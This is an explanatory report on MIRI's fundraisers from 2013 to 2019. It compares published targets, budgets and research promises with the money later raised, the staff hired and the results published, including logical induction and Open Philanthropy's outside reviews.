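# MIRI's fundraiser posts, 2013–2019: what was planned and what followed

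## MIRI and the purpose of its fundraiser posts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, that works on the safety of smarter-than-human artificial intelligence. Between 2013 and 2019 it ran ten fundraising drives, each with a start date, an end date and at least one published target. MIRI opened every drive with a post on its website, in which it reviewed its recent work, described its plans and asked readers to fund them. After the tenth drive it held no formal fundraiser until December 2025.

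MIRI wrote the posts to raise money, but they also recorded its intentions once or twice a year, often with figures. Readers can compare those intentions with what MIRI later raised, published and spent, and whom it hired. A fair comparison has to consider who was writing, for whom, and how firm each statement was.

### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute at first told the US tax authorities that its purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It used "Friendly" to describe AI with humane values. By 2012 it was doing research, teaching rationality and running the Singularity Summit, a public conference on future technology.

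Most of this changed within a few months. In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation despite the similar name, bought the Summit. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) told supporters that most of the proceeds would go into a fund for a future "Friendly AI team", not daily operations, so the institute still needed donations to run. The sale also led the institute to change its name, because both parties wanted to avoid confusion between their brands. MIRI (2013) announced its new name on 30 January 2013. It had deliberately chosen a general one after researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or partisan. The rationality teaching went to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which had developed within the institute during 2012 and now had its own finances.

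That left research, and in April MIRI (2013) narrowed that too. It would concentrate on the mathematical side of Friendly AI, meaning problems that could be stated precisely enough for a mathematician to work on. Groups at Oxford and Cambridge had taken up public outreach, and MIRI could not match their prestige. Very few people could do good strategic research on AI risk, but a mathematician might take up a well-posed problem without sharing MIRI's worries. MIRI planned to test the idea with small workshops costing about $5,000 each, and it did not commit to hiring: "We may hire new mathematical researchers, but we might not." Four years later it was asking donors to help it hire about ten people.

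Luke Muehlhauser, executive director since November 2011, led this change of course. He left for a research job at the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Nate Soares took over on 1 June 2015. Soares had attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013 while working at Google, and had been a MIRI research fellow for a little over a year. He took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum that June, less than two weeks after becoming director.

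Soares ran MIRI for the rest of the period, but Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, wrote its last three fundraiser posts. MIRI's website lists the 2017 and 2018 posts under Bourgon's name, and the 2018 and 2019 posts appear under his forum account. Because Bourgon ran MIRI's operations, there is some reason to take the budget forecasts in these posts seriously.

### Who paid for MIRI in 2013

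Muehlhauser broke down MIRI's income from March 2013 to February 2014 in MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014). He counted the year this way because gifts from a winter drive often arrived as late as February.

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Jed McCaleb, in the cryptocurrency XRP | $525,000 |
| Peter Thiel | $250,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $100,000 |
| Other individuals, including their employers' matching gifts | $690,000 |
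| Donated goods and services from Investling | $89,000 |
| Affinity card and similar schemes | $5,000 |
| Grants | $0 |

Three technology entrepreneurs gave more than half of the money. The largest gift, McCaleb's XRP, was a surprise, and its value was uncertain. Muehlhauser entered it at its price on the day of the donation. By late March 2014 MIRI had sold about a quarter of the holding for roughly $227,000, so the whole could well have been worth more than the sum in the table. The zero for grants leaves out Google Grants, a free advertising programme. MIRI had only begun to apply for grants in late 2013 and was waiting for answers.

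Muehlhauser also asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 how they first came across MIRI. Of about 35 who replied, 21 named Yudkowsky's posts on the blogs *Overcoming Bias* and *Less Wrong*, and another four named his Harry Potter fan fiction. Muehlhauser concluded that it was very hard to win donors who had not already spent time with these ideas. Most readers of the fundraiser posts therefore already knew the argument for MIRI's work, which may be why the early posts said so little about it.

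MIRI's fundraisers mattered most while it was small. In 2015 they brought in $960,000 of its revenue of about $1.6 million. By 2018 the annual fundraiser supplied less than a fifth of the money raised, and large single gifts and grants were bringing in more.

### How the posts changed

The four posts of 2013 and 2014 announced matching challenges, in which large donors promise to add a set sum for each dollar that others give, up to a cap. In the first, in July 2013, MIRI (2013) offered to match gifts dollar for dollar up to $200,000, with money from Tallinn and three other donors. The post listed MIRI's accomplishments in the year so far and "Future Plans You Can Help Support". That winter, MIRI (2013) again listed accomplishments and plans, but covered accomplishments since the launch of the previous drive. MIRI's *2014 Summer Matching Challenge* (2014) and *2014 Winter Matching Challenge*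 (2014) did the same. None of the four posts included a budget or gave the cost of any plan.

Matching makes the totals hard to interpret. *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!* (2013) reports that in the drive just before this period, MIRI met a goal of $115,000 by "raising a total of $230,000". The first figure excludes the matching money and the second includes it. In the winter 2013 drive, Thiel matched ordinary gifts one to one but gave three dollars for every dollar from new large donors, people who had never given MIRI $5,000 in total and now gave or pledged at least that much. Thiel's matching was capped at $250,000, so other donors could have exhausted it with $250,000 of their own, or with as little as $83,000 if every gift had earned the triple match.

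It is also hard to know how much of the matching money depended on the match. In winter 2014 Thiel pledged $150,000 unconditionally and a further $100,000 only if others gave the same amount. But in *Grants and fundraisers*, its July 2015 announcement that it would try an alternative to matching, MIRI conceded that most of its large donors were happy to give regardless. It cited scepticism about matching from GiveWell and the effective altruism writer Ben Kuhn, and added that matching drew attention away from the projects the money could pay for.

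In its summer 2015 fundraiser, MIRI (2015) dropped donation matching and published five targets, from $250,000 to $6 million, describing what it would do at each. The lowest would let it add one to three researchers, and at the highest it would split the research team into several groups to try different approaches to the problem. Thirteen companion posts over two months explained the targets and the thinking behind MIRI's research.

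*MIRI's 2015 Winter Fundraiser* (Soares, 2015) added a budget of $1.825 million for the coming year: $700,000 for existing researchers, $150,000 for new ones, $475,000 for administrators, $250,000 for rent and other running costs, and $250,000 for workshops and similar events. Donors could now see what a plan cost and later check whether MIRI had spent the money that way.

From then on MIRI set its targets largely by reserves and runway. Runway is how long reserves, the money in hand, would cover planned spending, so it shrinks if planned spending grows and reserves stay the same. MIRI (2016) expected to spend $2–2.2 million in the following year and put its runway at about 14 months, which implies reserves of about $2.3–2.6 million. At its 2015 rate of spending, the same money would have lasted about a year and a half. In 2015 MIRI had aimed to keep twelve months of runway, but MIRI (2017)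 judged that a larger organisation needed eighteen and built that into its targets.

The most elaborate model came in 2018. Bourgon estimated a range for each major category of spending and combined them into a range for the whole of 2019, $4.4–5.5 million, with a point estimate (the single most likely figure) of $4.8 million. Nearly all the uncertainty came from the number of researchers MIRI would hire. The targets followed the rule of thumb that each year's income should pay for the next year's spending. MIRI had raised about $4.3 million so far that year (MIRI 2018), so the first target was $500,000, enough to reach the point estimate, and the second was $1.2 million, enough to reach the top of the range. For the 2019 fundraiser, Bourgon reused much the same model but asked for a single sum, $1 million.

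Many of the results appeared in separate annual reviews. Muehlhauser wrote a five-part review of 2013, then a much shorter one, MIRI's *2014 in review* (2015), in which he admitted that the long version had taken more effort than it was worth. Bourgon took over with MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016). He set out to compare the year's activities with MIRI's earlier goals and predictions in MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), and compared actual with projected spending by category in MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019).

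The reviews are better evidence than the lists of accomplishments in the fundraiser posts, where MIRI had no need to mention what it had left undone. But some reviews were slow to appear. The review of 2015 came out at the end of July 2016, and MIRI added a link to its review of 2017 two days after the 2018 drive opened.

### Targets, promises, forecasts and goals

The posts mix statements of four kinds, and it would be a mistake to score them all alike.

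A *funding target* is a sum that MIRI asked for, usually with an account of what it would do if it raised that much. In 2016, for example, MIRI wrote that reaching its "basic target" of $750,000 would let it move ahead comfortably with its plans to grow. Missing a target means that donors gave less than MIRI asked for. It does not necessarily mean that the plan failed, since money can come in by other routes. The 2016 drive ended about $160,000 short, but gifts in November and December made up the difference. MIRI also did not expect to reach every target it published. It called some of its summer 2015 targets "quite ambitious", and one of that year's targets was $6 million, when MIRI had generally raised about $1 million a year.

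A *promised activity* is something MIRI said it would do. In July 2013 it promised ebook editions of two collections, the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, and a debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. A miss here does reflect on MIRI, because it largely controlled the work. However, the promise had no date. The debate appeared within weeks. In both 2014 posts MIRI was still "finishing the editing" of the Sequences, and the book came out in March 2015, about twenty months after the promise. MIRI kept its word, but a donor who gave in 2013 expecting the book that year would have had reason to complain.

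A *forecast* is an estimate of what will happen, such as the $4.4–5.5 million range for spending in 2019. If the outcome falls outside the range, the model was wrong, sometimes for welcome reasons. MIRI spent more in 2018 than Bourgon had forecast because donors gave far more than expected and it found uses for the money. Bourgon acknowledged that the 2019 model did not account for this link between raising more and spending more. Some forecasts were also conditional. The 2017 budget figures described what MIRI would spend if its hiring plan succeeded, so they cannot be judged apart from the hiring.

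The plan to hire around ten new research staff over two years was a goal, and people set goals that they may well miss. Muehlhauser had called the $1.7 million that MIRI hoped to raise in 2014 a "stretch" goal and warned of "a substantial probability we will fail to meet it". In May 2019, with the target of ten hires still standing, Bourgon thought six to eight the most likely result by the end of that year. MIRI could honestly state both numbers, because ten was a target and six to eight was a forecast. Falling short of ten would show that MIRI had grown more slowly than it wanted, but Bourgon's ability to predict should be judged by the forecast.

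### MIRI's own account and the outside records

Almost all the evidence about what MIRI planned and what followed comes from MIRI itself. It counted the donations, listed the publications, reported the hires and graded its own research progress.

The outside records are mainly financial. US charities file a public tax return each year, the Form 990, and MIRI also posts audited financial statements. Neither matches the reviews exactly. The 2013 review covers a different twelve months from the tax return. In 2018 Bourgon counted the renovation of a new office as spending, whereas accountants treat it as an asset that loses value over several years. Small differences between the reviews and these records therefore don't indicate misreporting.

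Funders' grant pages are a second check and also include some judgement of the research. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended $500,000 for MIRI despite "strong reservations" about its research. It had first commissioned reviews of five results that MIRI considered among its best. In October 2017 it followed with $3.75 million over three years. MIRI staff read both pages before publication, so the pages are not wholly independent. Two smaller funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Effective Altruism Funds, also publish their grants. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* puts the total from all three at a little over $16 million by July 2022, most of it from Open Philanthropy.

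Research is harder to check from outside. Anyone can see whether a promised paper exists, but in 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep its results private by default, and readers then depended heavily on its own account of its progress. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) includes a complaint from supporters that they lacked the data to weigh MIRI against other places to give. MIRI (2020) did report less concrete progress than it had expected on the research it had described two years earlier. Such admissions deserve more weight than its expressions of excitement, because an organisation that lives on donations has little to gain by inventing a disappointment.

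## Funding targets and the money raised

MIRI's ten drives brought in about $7 million, including matching funds, and more than a third of it came in December 2017. MIRI reached its lowest published target in eight drives and missed it in 2016 and 2019. It reached its highest target in five: the four matching challenges of 2013 and 2014, and the 2017 drive.

The meaning of these scores depends on how MIRI set its targets. In 2013 and 2014 the target was the most that MIRI's matching donors would pay. In 2015 it was the amount a plan would cost. From 2016 MIRI calculated its targets from its reserves or its next budget.

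| Drive | Published targets | Amount raised | Donors | Matching money in the total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2013 | $200,000 (cap) | $400,000 | "Dozens" | Yes, half |
| Winter 2013 | $250,000 (cap) | No total published; about $333,000–$400,000 by calculation | Not published | Yes, $250,000 |
| Summer 2014 | $200,000 (cap) | Just over $400,000 | 116 | Yes, about half |
| Winter 2014 | $100,000 (cap) | $200,000 | 83 | Yes, half |
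| Summer 2015 | $250,000; $500,000; $1.5m; $3m; $6m | $631,957 | 263 | No formal match |
| Winter 2015 | $150,000; $450,000; $1m; $6m | $351,298, later revised to $328,148 | 175 | No formal match, but some surprise matching gifts |
| Autumn 2016 | $750,000; $1m; $1.25m | $589,248, later revised to $595,947 | 251 | Employers' matches only |
| 2017 | $625,000; $850,000; $1.25m | $2,504,625 | 358 | Yes, including a $300,000 match |
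| 2018 | $500,000; $1.2m | $951,817 | 348 | Yes, about 37% |
| 2019 | $1m | $601,120 | Over 259 | Yes, including $45,915 from Facebook |

In most drives MIRI also counted employers' matching donations. It kept correcting its records after a drive closed, so its publications don't always agree. *Fundraising success* (2018) gives 358 donors for the 2017 drive, while the *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018) gives 341. The counter on MIRI's 2018 fundraiser page stops at $946,981, slightly below the total in *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019).

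### Matching caps, 2013–2014

Jaan Tallinn, Loren Merritt, Rick Schwall and Alexei Andreev put up the money for MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge* (2013). According to *2013 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2013), MIRI announced on Facebook on the last evening of the drive that it was $555 short, and eight minutes later Benjamin Hoffman donated exactly $555.

MIRI (2014) offered the same terms the next summer, and Tallinn and Schwall were again among the matching donors. It also accepted more than 850,000 units of Stellar, Jed McCaleb's new cryptocurrency. MIRI's *2014 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2014) leaves these out of the total because their value was unstable.

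MIRI reached all four caps, but that doesn't show how much more its donors would have given. MIRI finished its winter 2013 fundraiser three weeks early, and its *Winter 2013 Fundraiser Completed!* advised anyone still choosing between MIRI and CFAR to give to CFAR.

MIRI never published a total for that winter drive, but the terms set by MIRI put limits on it. Call the ordinary gifts, which Thiel matched one to one, *x*, and the new large donors' gifts, which he matched three to one, *y*. His $250,000 cap then means that

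*x* + 3*y* = $250,000

while the donors themselves gave *x* + *y*, which could be anything from about $83,000 to $250,000.

There were ten new large donors, and each had to give or pledge at least $5,000, so *y* was at least $50,000. Thiel therefore paid at least $150,000 to match their gifts and had at most $100,000 left to match everyone else's. This narrows the range for donors' gifts to between $83,000 and $150,000, and for the whole drive to between $333,000 and $400,000. That total is consistent with *MIRI's 2015 Winter Fundraiser*, in which Soares wrote that the $631,957 raised in summer 2015 had beaten MIRI's record by over $200,000, so no earlier drive can have raised more than about $432,000.

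On these figures, each dollar from other donors drew between $1.67 and $3 from Thiel. The figures don't show whether he would have given that money anyway. In winter 2014 he again committed $250,000, but MIRI disclosed in a footnote that only $100,000 of it was tied to the match. If Thiel had already settled on giving $250,000 a year, the 2013 match added nothing to what he gave. The 2014 match could have added at most $100,000 from him.

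A match can also persuade smaller donors to give more or give sooner. Muehlhauser (2015), in *January 2015 Newsletter*, reported that the winter 2014 drive had raised $200,000, so other donors supplied the $100,000 needed. Nobody can say how much of that they would have given without the match.

Matching funds more clearly add to the total raised when they come from people with no attachment to MIRI. In 2014 MIRI also received about $175,000 through SV Gives, a one-day Silicon Valley fundraiser. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) attributes about $63,000 of this to prizes and matching funds from donors who would not normally have supported MIRI. Thiel, by contrast, was one of MIRI's largest regular backers until he stopped giving in 2015.

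### The $1.7 million goal

Separately from the drives, Muehlhauser wanted MIRI to raise $1.7 million between March 2014 and March 2015. When he announced this goal, he expected to spend more of his time on fundraising, but MIRI soon decided to concentrate on recruiting instead.

MIRI raised $1,237,557 in calendar year 2014, about 73% of its goal. The goal's period differed from the calendar year by two months because MIRI had changed its accounting, but Muehlhauser accepted that the result was "far short". The summer and winter drives raised about $600,000. Most of the rest came from SV Gives, Thiel's unconditional gift and a further $105,000 in XRP from McCaleb.

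Excluding McCaleb's large gifts in both years, donations had grown only slightly since 2013. The goal required much faster growth, and MIRI had stopped the extra effort meant to produce it. Muehlhauser still thought recruiting had been the right priority, but he judged that the research programme had grown less than he wanted, mostly because MIRI lacked the staff to start new recruitment projects.

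### Menus of plans, 2015

For its summer 2015 fundraiser, MIRI told donors what it would do with different amounts of money. *Targets 1 and 2* (2015) describes the two lowest levels in detail. At $250,000, MIRI would hire the best candidates from its summer workshops. At $500,000, it would expand to about ten core researchers and pay visiting professors' summer salaries. It would also hire one or two specialists in type theory, a field between mathematics and computer science, to build tools for studying programs that reason about themselves. At $1.5 million, MIRI would employ someone to recruit leading mathematicians from around the world, and at $3 million it would strengthen its basic operations and begin to lengthen its runway.

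MIRI passed the first target with four weeks left and the second with one week left. It raised $631,957 in total, 26% above the second target and well under half of the third. Soares credited medium-sized donors, since many more people gave between $5,000 and $50,000 than in earlier drives. In the comments on MIRI's *Less Wrong* announcement, readers reported gifts ranging from $10 to $25,000. The drive had no formal matching, but one reader who had already given about $15,000 offered to match the next five donations of exactly $1,001, and other donors made all five.

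Bourgon judged the new format a success. The summer total was well above the previous year's $400,000, half of which had come from three matching donors. But MIRI might have raised more with any format, because public interest in AI risk had also risen sharply, helped by Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

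The winter drive had a similar set of targets but was less successful. MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016) first reported a total of $351,298. The newsletter reprinted in Future of Life Institute's *Why MIRI matters and other MIRI news* (2016) gives almost the same figure and mentions some surprise matching donors. Six months later, MIRI's annual review put the total at $328,148, and this lower figure fits the $960,000 MIRI later gave for both 2015 drives combined. MIRI noted that it often made small corrections to its donation records, but it did not explain this correction of about $23,000.

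Either total falls between the first winter target of $150,000 and the second of $450,000. Soares had written that MIRI might skip its 2016 summer fundraiser if it reached the second target. MIRI missed that target but skipped the summer fundraiser anyway. By August 2016 it had received a single gift of $300,000 from outside the winter drive, more than twice the amount by which the drive had missed the second target. Donors could see from the menus how MIRI ranked its plans, but the menus were a poor guide to what it would do after raising a given sum.

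### Targets from reserves and budgets, 2016–2018

In 2016 MIRI replaced its summer and winter drives with a single one in the autumn. It set three targets, based largely on runway (MIRI, 2016). If it raised $750,000, it would grow with some caution. The middle target, $1 million, would cover about half a year's spending. With $1.25 million, MIRI could hire faster than it expected to without much risk of falling below a year's runway.

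Donors gave $589,248, nearly half of it in the last week. MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) gives two possible explanations for the shortfall. Many donors were waiting until the end of the year, or support was falling. MIRI thought the first more likely, and December's donations supported this view. Supporters gave about $430,000 that month without a fundraiser, which MIRI found was more than in either of the previous two Decembers, when it had run winter fundraisers. Later gifts had made up the shortfall by 22 December.

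MIRI had based its plan on a poor forecast. Excluding grants, it had expected four fifths of its donations to arrive during the drive and the rest outside it. For a drive of about $596,000, that implies roughly $149,000 outside it over the year. MIRI received nearly three times that amount in December alone. It ended each of its next three drives on 31 December.

For the 2017 drive, MIRI estimated how much it would need to keep eighteen months of runway at different hiring rates. It assumed that a third of its donations up to the start of 2019 would come during the drive. It did not count on large surprise gifts, calling it "unwise to bank on unpredictable windfalls".

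Four windfalls then supplied $1.53 million, or 61% of the total. Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave $763,970, and the bitcoin investor Christian Calderon gave $367,575. Three professional poker players, Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley, contributed $300,000 through a matching challenge that also covered nine other organisations. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports work on risks to humanity's survival, gave $100,000.

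Without the windfalls, the drive would still have raised about $973,000 from ordinary donors. That is more than the $850,000 MIRI wanted for its full two-year growth plan, but less than its top target of $1.25 million. The windfalls brought the total to double the top target. The drive remained MIRI's largest until the 2025 fundraiser, which raised about $3.4 million against a goal of $6 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*.

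About two thirds of the money raised in the 2017 drive, $1.65 million, came in cryptocurrency. Over the whole year MIRI raised $5.85 million, about 42% of it in cryptocurrency, including an anonymous gift of Ethereum worth $1.01 million in May. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) calls the year an outlier and compares it with 2013, when McCaleb's gift of XRP supplied a third of contributions. Without cryptocurrency, MIRI would still have raised about $3.4 million in 2017, about 50% more than its total for 2016, although $1.25 million of that was a grant from Open Philanthropy.

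In the 2018 drive, after the cryptocurrency boom had ended, MIRI raised $951,817, passing its first target of $500,000 but not its second of $1.2 million. Cryptocurrency holders gave only about 6% of the total, or less than $60,000, down from $1.65 million in the previous drive. This drop was larger than the fall in the drive's total.

Excluding the poker players' matches, other money fell from about $850,000 in 2017 to about $665,000 in 2018. Including them, it appears to have risen slightly, to $895,000, because the players paid their 2017 match in cryptocurrency but apparently paid much of their 2018 match in other money. Their 2018 challenge, renamed the Double Up Drive, matched $229,000 of gifts to MIRI, far more than all the cryptocurrency MIRI received in that drive.

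By 2018, matching had returned in a different form. It accounted for about 37% of the 2018 total, and much of it came from pools that MIRI's donors competed for with other charities' donors. On Giving Tuesday, an annual day of charitable giving, Facebook and PayPal matched donations up to a total of $7 million, which ran out in about 16 seconds. Eleven MIRI donors made 20 donations in time and secured $40,072. WeTrust, a company running a fundraiser in Ethereum, allocated matching funds based on the sums given, with heavy weight on the number of donors. MIRI had 64 qualifying donations, against 22 for the charity in second place, and received more than 91% of the matching funds.

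These pools would probably have gone to other charities if MIRI's supporters had not acted, so they are better evidence of a real gain to MIRI than the 2013 and 2014 matches, which its own backers had funded. The Double Up Drive is harder to judge because the poker player Aaron Merchak provided $200,000 of matching funds for only two organisations, MIRI and Raising for Effective Giving, which administered the challenge. He might have given to MIRI without a match.

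### Why the 2019 drive fell short

MIRI (2019) asked for $1 million in its 2019 fundraiser, enough to begin 2020 with reserves for 1.25 to 1.5 years. It raised $601,120. The shortfall had little practical effect, since MIRI planned to spend about $6.8 million in 2020 and the missing $399,000 would have covered about three weeks. MIRI still began the year with reserves for 1.2 to 1.4 years. The result was more worrying as a measure of donors' support, because the total was 37% lower than in 2018.

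Colm Ó Riain, MIRI's head of growth, suggested eight possible reasons in MIRI's review of the drive and said MIRI did not know how much each had mattered. The first was the price of cryptocurrency, especially Ethereum, which was much lower than in 2017. Some donors had told MIRI they were waiting for a better price. The lower price helps explain why MIRI could not repeat its 2017 result, but it explains little of the fall after 2018, because cryptocurrency had brought in less than $60,000 in the 2018 drive and the total fell by about $351,000.

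Ó Riain also cited changes in how the US taxes donations, which had led some supporters to alter the size and timing of their gifts. These changes took effect in 2018, so they already applied to that year's fundraiser. They could explain a further fall only if donors were slow to respond or had begun to combine several years' gifts into one.

The figures give more support to his point about matching. MIRI took part in three outside matches in 2018 and only one in 2019. Ó Riain was concerned that this made the drive less attractive to donors who wanted their gifts to go further, but MIRI also received less matching money. Facebook and the Double Up Drive together provided about $269,000 in 2018. In 2019 Facebook provided $45,915 and the Double Up Drive nothing. The difference, about $223,000, is nearly two thirds of the fall in the total.

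Much of that money had come from a few rich poker players, so this explanation overlaps with another on Ó Riain's list, MIRI's dependence on large donors. He wrote that one to four large donors strongly affected the result each year, and that many gave only once or occasionally. In 2019 MIRI received no gift above $100,000 and only two above $50,000. One gift the size of Buterin's would have brought the total well past $1 million.

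Support from donors other than the largest also seems to have been falling, so bad luck with large donors probably does not explain the whole decline. Excluding its four largest sources, the 2017 drive raised about $973,000. The 2018 drive raised about $723,000 excluding the Double Up match, and the 2019 drive, which had no comparable gift to exclude, raised $601,120. The comparison is rough because high cryptocurrency prices had also increased some smaller gifts in 2017, and MIRI did not publish a list of its largest gifts for 2018.

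Ó Riain gave three more reasons. Several donors had cited MIRI's policy of keeping its research private. Some might have thought that a larger MIRI had less use for an extra dollar. Others had stopped "earning to give" (working in a well-paid job in order to donate) and now worked directly on the problems they cared about. The number of donors fell from 348 to just over 259, but this is little help in testing these reasons because more people gave anonymously in 2019, and MIRI counted all anonymous donors as one.

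The last suggestion was that MIRI's own advice may have moved some gifts forward into 2017 and 2018, because it had tended to answer "now" when supporters asked whether to give now or later. Its public advice had been more balanced. In the 2017 fundraiser post, MIRI told long-time supporters that this might be a better year than usual to fund other projects. If donors did give earlier, it is fairer to judge the last three fundraisers together. They raised about $4.06 million, against lowest targets that add up to $2.125 million.

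## Research promised and research delivered

In its early fundraiser posts, MIRI mostly promised things donors could check for themselves, such as books, workshops and papers. It delivered nearly all of them, though some came late. Its later promises are harder to assess because MIRI was by then asking donors to fund lines of research whose success nobody could guarantee, and from 2017 it kept much of the work private.

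### Books, workshops and a research agenda, 2013–2014

In July 2013 MIRI said it would hold many more research workshops. By that winter's fundraiser it had held three, including its first in Europe, and a fourth was about to begin. In July 2014 MIRI listed only one workshop since the previous fundraiser, although it now also supported eight independent discussion and research groups around the world.

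MIRI was slow to publish the edited Sequences but quicker with its other ebooks. By December 2013 it had released the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and promised *Smarter Than Us*, a short introduction to AI risk by Stuart Armstrong, which it published within about seven months.

A more important promise followed in July 2014, when MIRI told donors that it was writing an overview of its technical agenda. MIRI released this in December, just after the winter drive had reached its cap, so donors to that drive gave before they could read it. Soares and Benya Fallenstein, the two researchers MIRI had hired that year, wrote the overview. MIRI later renamed it *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Its main problems were:

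- logical uncertainty and naturalized induction: how a system should judge mathematical claims it has not had time to prove, and how it should learn about a world that it is itself part of;
- decision theory: how it should choose when, for example, others can predict its choice;
- Vingean reflection: how it can trust a more capable successor whose reasoning it cannot follow step by step;
- error tolerance: how its makers can still correct it after they have made a mistake;
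- value specification: how they can convey to it what people want.

MIRI's summer 2015 fundraiser reached the target for hiring type theorists, but in March 2017 MIRI still had none. It put off the hire for at least another six months and left some of the work to an intern.

### Logical induction and the machine-learning agenda

MIRI made its best-known advance on the agenda in 2016, on the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical facts that have not been worked out. Someone who has not calculated the billionth digit of pi might sensibly give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10%. Standard probability theory cannot justify this, because it assumes a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, and the digit follows from the definition of pi.

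In "Logical Induction", Scott Garrabrant and other MIRI researchers solved the problem by imagining a stock market. Each mathematical claim has a share that pays a dollar if the claim is true, and its price is the claim's probability. A logical inductor sets prices so that no trader with a practical strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. If the prices did not reflect a pattern in the digits of pi, some trader could profit from it indefinitely, so the prices have to reflect the pattern, often long before anyone could prove the individual claims.

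Garrabrant's team also found an algorithm that does this. It is far too slow to use, but MIRI wanted it for the understanding it gave. Soares pointed out that a few years earlier nobody at MIRI could have written any theory of how to assign such probabilities. Logical inductors can also hold sensible beliefs about their own beliefs without paradox. This helped MIRI with several problems in Vingean reflection, a topic it had planned to give less attention that year.

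The other large project of 2016 went less well. In May MIRI had announced a second research agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", led by the researcher Jessica Taylor. MIRI (2016) expected it to take about half of its research effort. Taylor's group would develop theory for aligning very capable AI systems, assuming these would resemble the machine-learning systems of the time. Most of the work concerned error tolerance and value specification, and Soares predicted modest progress in both.

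Both fell short. MIRI explained that the work was still at a very early stage and that its researchers had spent much of the year writing up results and proposals. By mid-2017, less than a year after the autumn 2016 fundraiser, Taylor, who led the machine-learning half of the programme, and her colleague Patrick LaVictoire had left. MIRI announced their departures in a newsletter that the Future of Life Institute reprinted. MIRI (2018) reported that it had reduced its focus on the agenda, which seemed less tractable than its other work. The departures also caused the largest gap between MIRI's budget and its spending in 2017, so it had probably not planned for them.

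### Outside judgements, 2016–2017

In 2015 MIRI said it was looking for ways to get public feedback on its agenda from independent researchers. The fullest feedback came from Open Philanthropy in 2016, before its first grant to MIRI. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI chose five recent results, with some preference for the work of newer staff. Eight academics and four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) took part in the review.

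Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on reflection in formal logic. Open Philanthropy compared the five results to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Since 2016, AI has advanced mostly through deep learning, which strengthens this objection. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the reasoning on the three finished papers.

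The academics did not see logical induction because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Only Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk, and Christiano reviewed it, after hearing it presented.

Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years. It settled on $500,000, partly because it doubted its own assessment. It had doubts because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. It also credited MIRI with drawing attention to the alignment problem early and hoped for better results from the machine-learning agenda. MIRI cut that agenda back the following year, but Open Philanthropy increased its support.

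Before the review, MIRI predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed unless they had time for much longer discussions, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews are weaker evidence against the work, but a donor with less time than the reviewers would have had little hope of judging it. MIRI also defended the research in comments that Open Philanthropy posted, arguing that a theory of reasoning under limited deduction would make it easier to design systems whose reasoning people understand in principle.

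Dewey explained his own doubts in 2017, after spending more than 100 hours on the question. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, but he knew of no case in which a complete theory of this kind had helped anyone design or fix a real AI system. Few AI researchers had become advocates of MIRI's approach. He estimated a chance of about 20% that the work, if it matured, would significantly help make AI safe. He then halved this to 10% because he expected other methods, particularly training AI to reason in ways that people approve of, to leave little for it to do. He still thought the research was worth supporting at roughly its current scale, since few others would pay for it.

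Soares replied that small mistakes early in a design can be very hard to undo. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose a way of marking the end of a piece of text, and decades later programmers were still dealing with the security flaws it caused. He also argued that a theory of logical uncertainty might become as useful to AI researchers as Bayesian probability was, but a year later he wrote that logical induction had no practical relevance to people working in machine learning.

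In late 2016, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, decided to donate to MIRI for the first time. He disagreed with part of Open Philanthropy's assessment and thought the comparison with a graduate student was unfair, because MIRI had first had to work out how to state its problems. He was not convinced that MIRI's agenda, or any other, would solve AI safety, and he wanted people to try several. Other groups were now building a research field close to mainstream AI, so MIRI's approach was a shrinking part of AI safety research and extra money for it seemed more valuable to him.

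Cotton-Barratt also donated because MIRI was putting more effort into explaining its work. But in March 2017, MIRI reported that Soares considered the time spent drafting write-ups one of its main errors of 2016, and it planned to spend less time on papers.

### MIRI's own scorecard

MIRI also graded its own progress on a scale from 1 ("limited") through 3 ("modest") to 5 ("sizable"). Soares made the predictions for 2015–2017, and Garrabrant made those for 2018. Garrabrant also regrouped the research problems, combining logical uncertainty and naturalized induction into "embedded world-models", and most of Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value specification into "robust delegation". He added "subsystem alignment", the problem of preventing parts of an AI system from working against each other.

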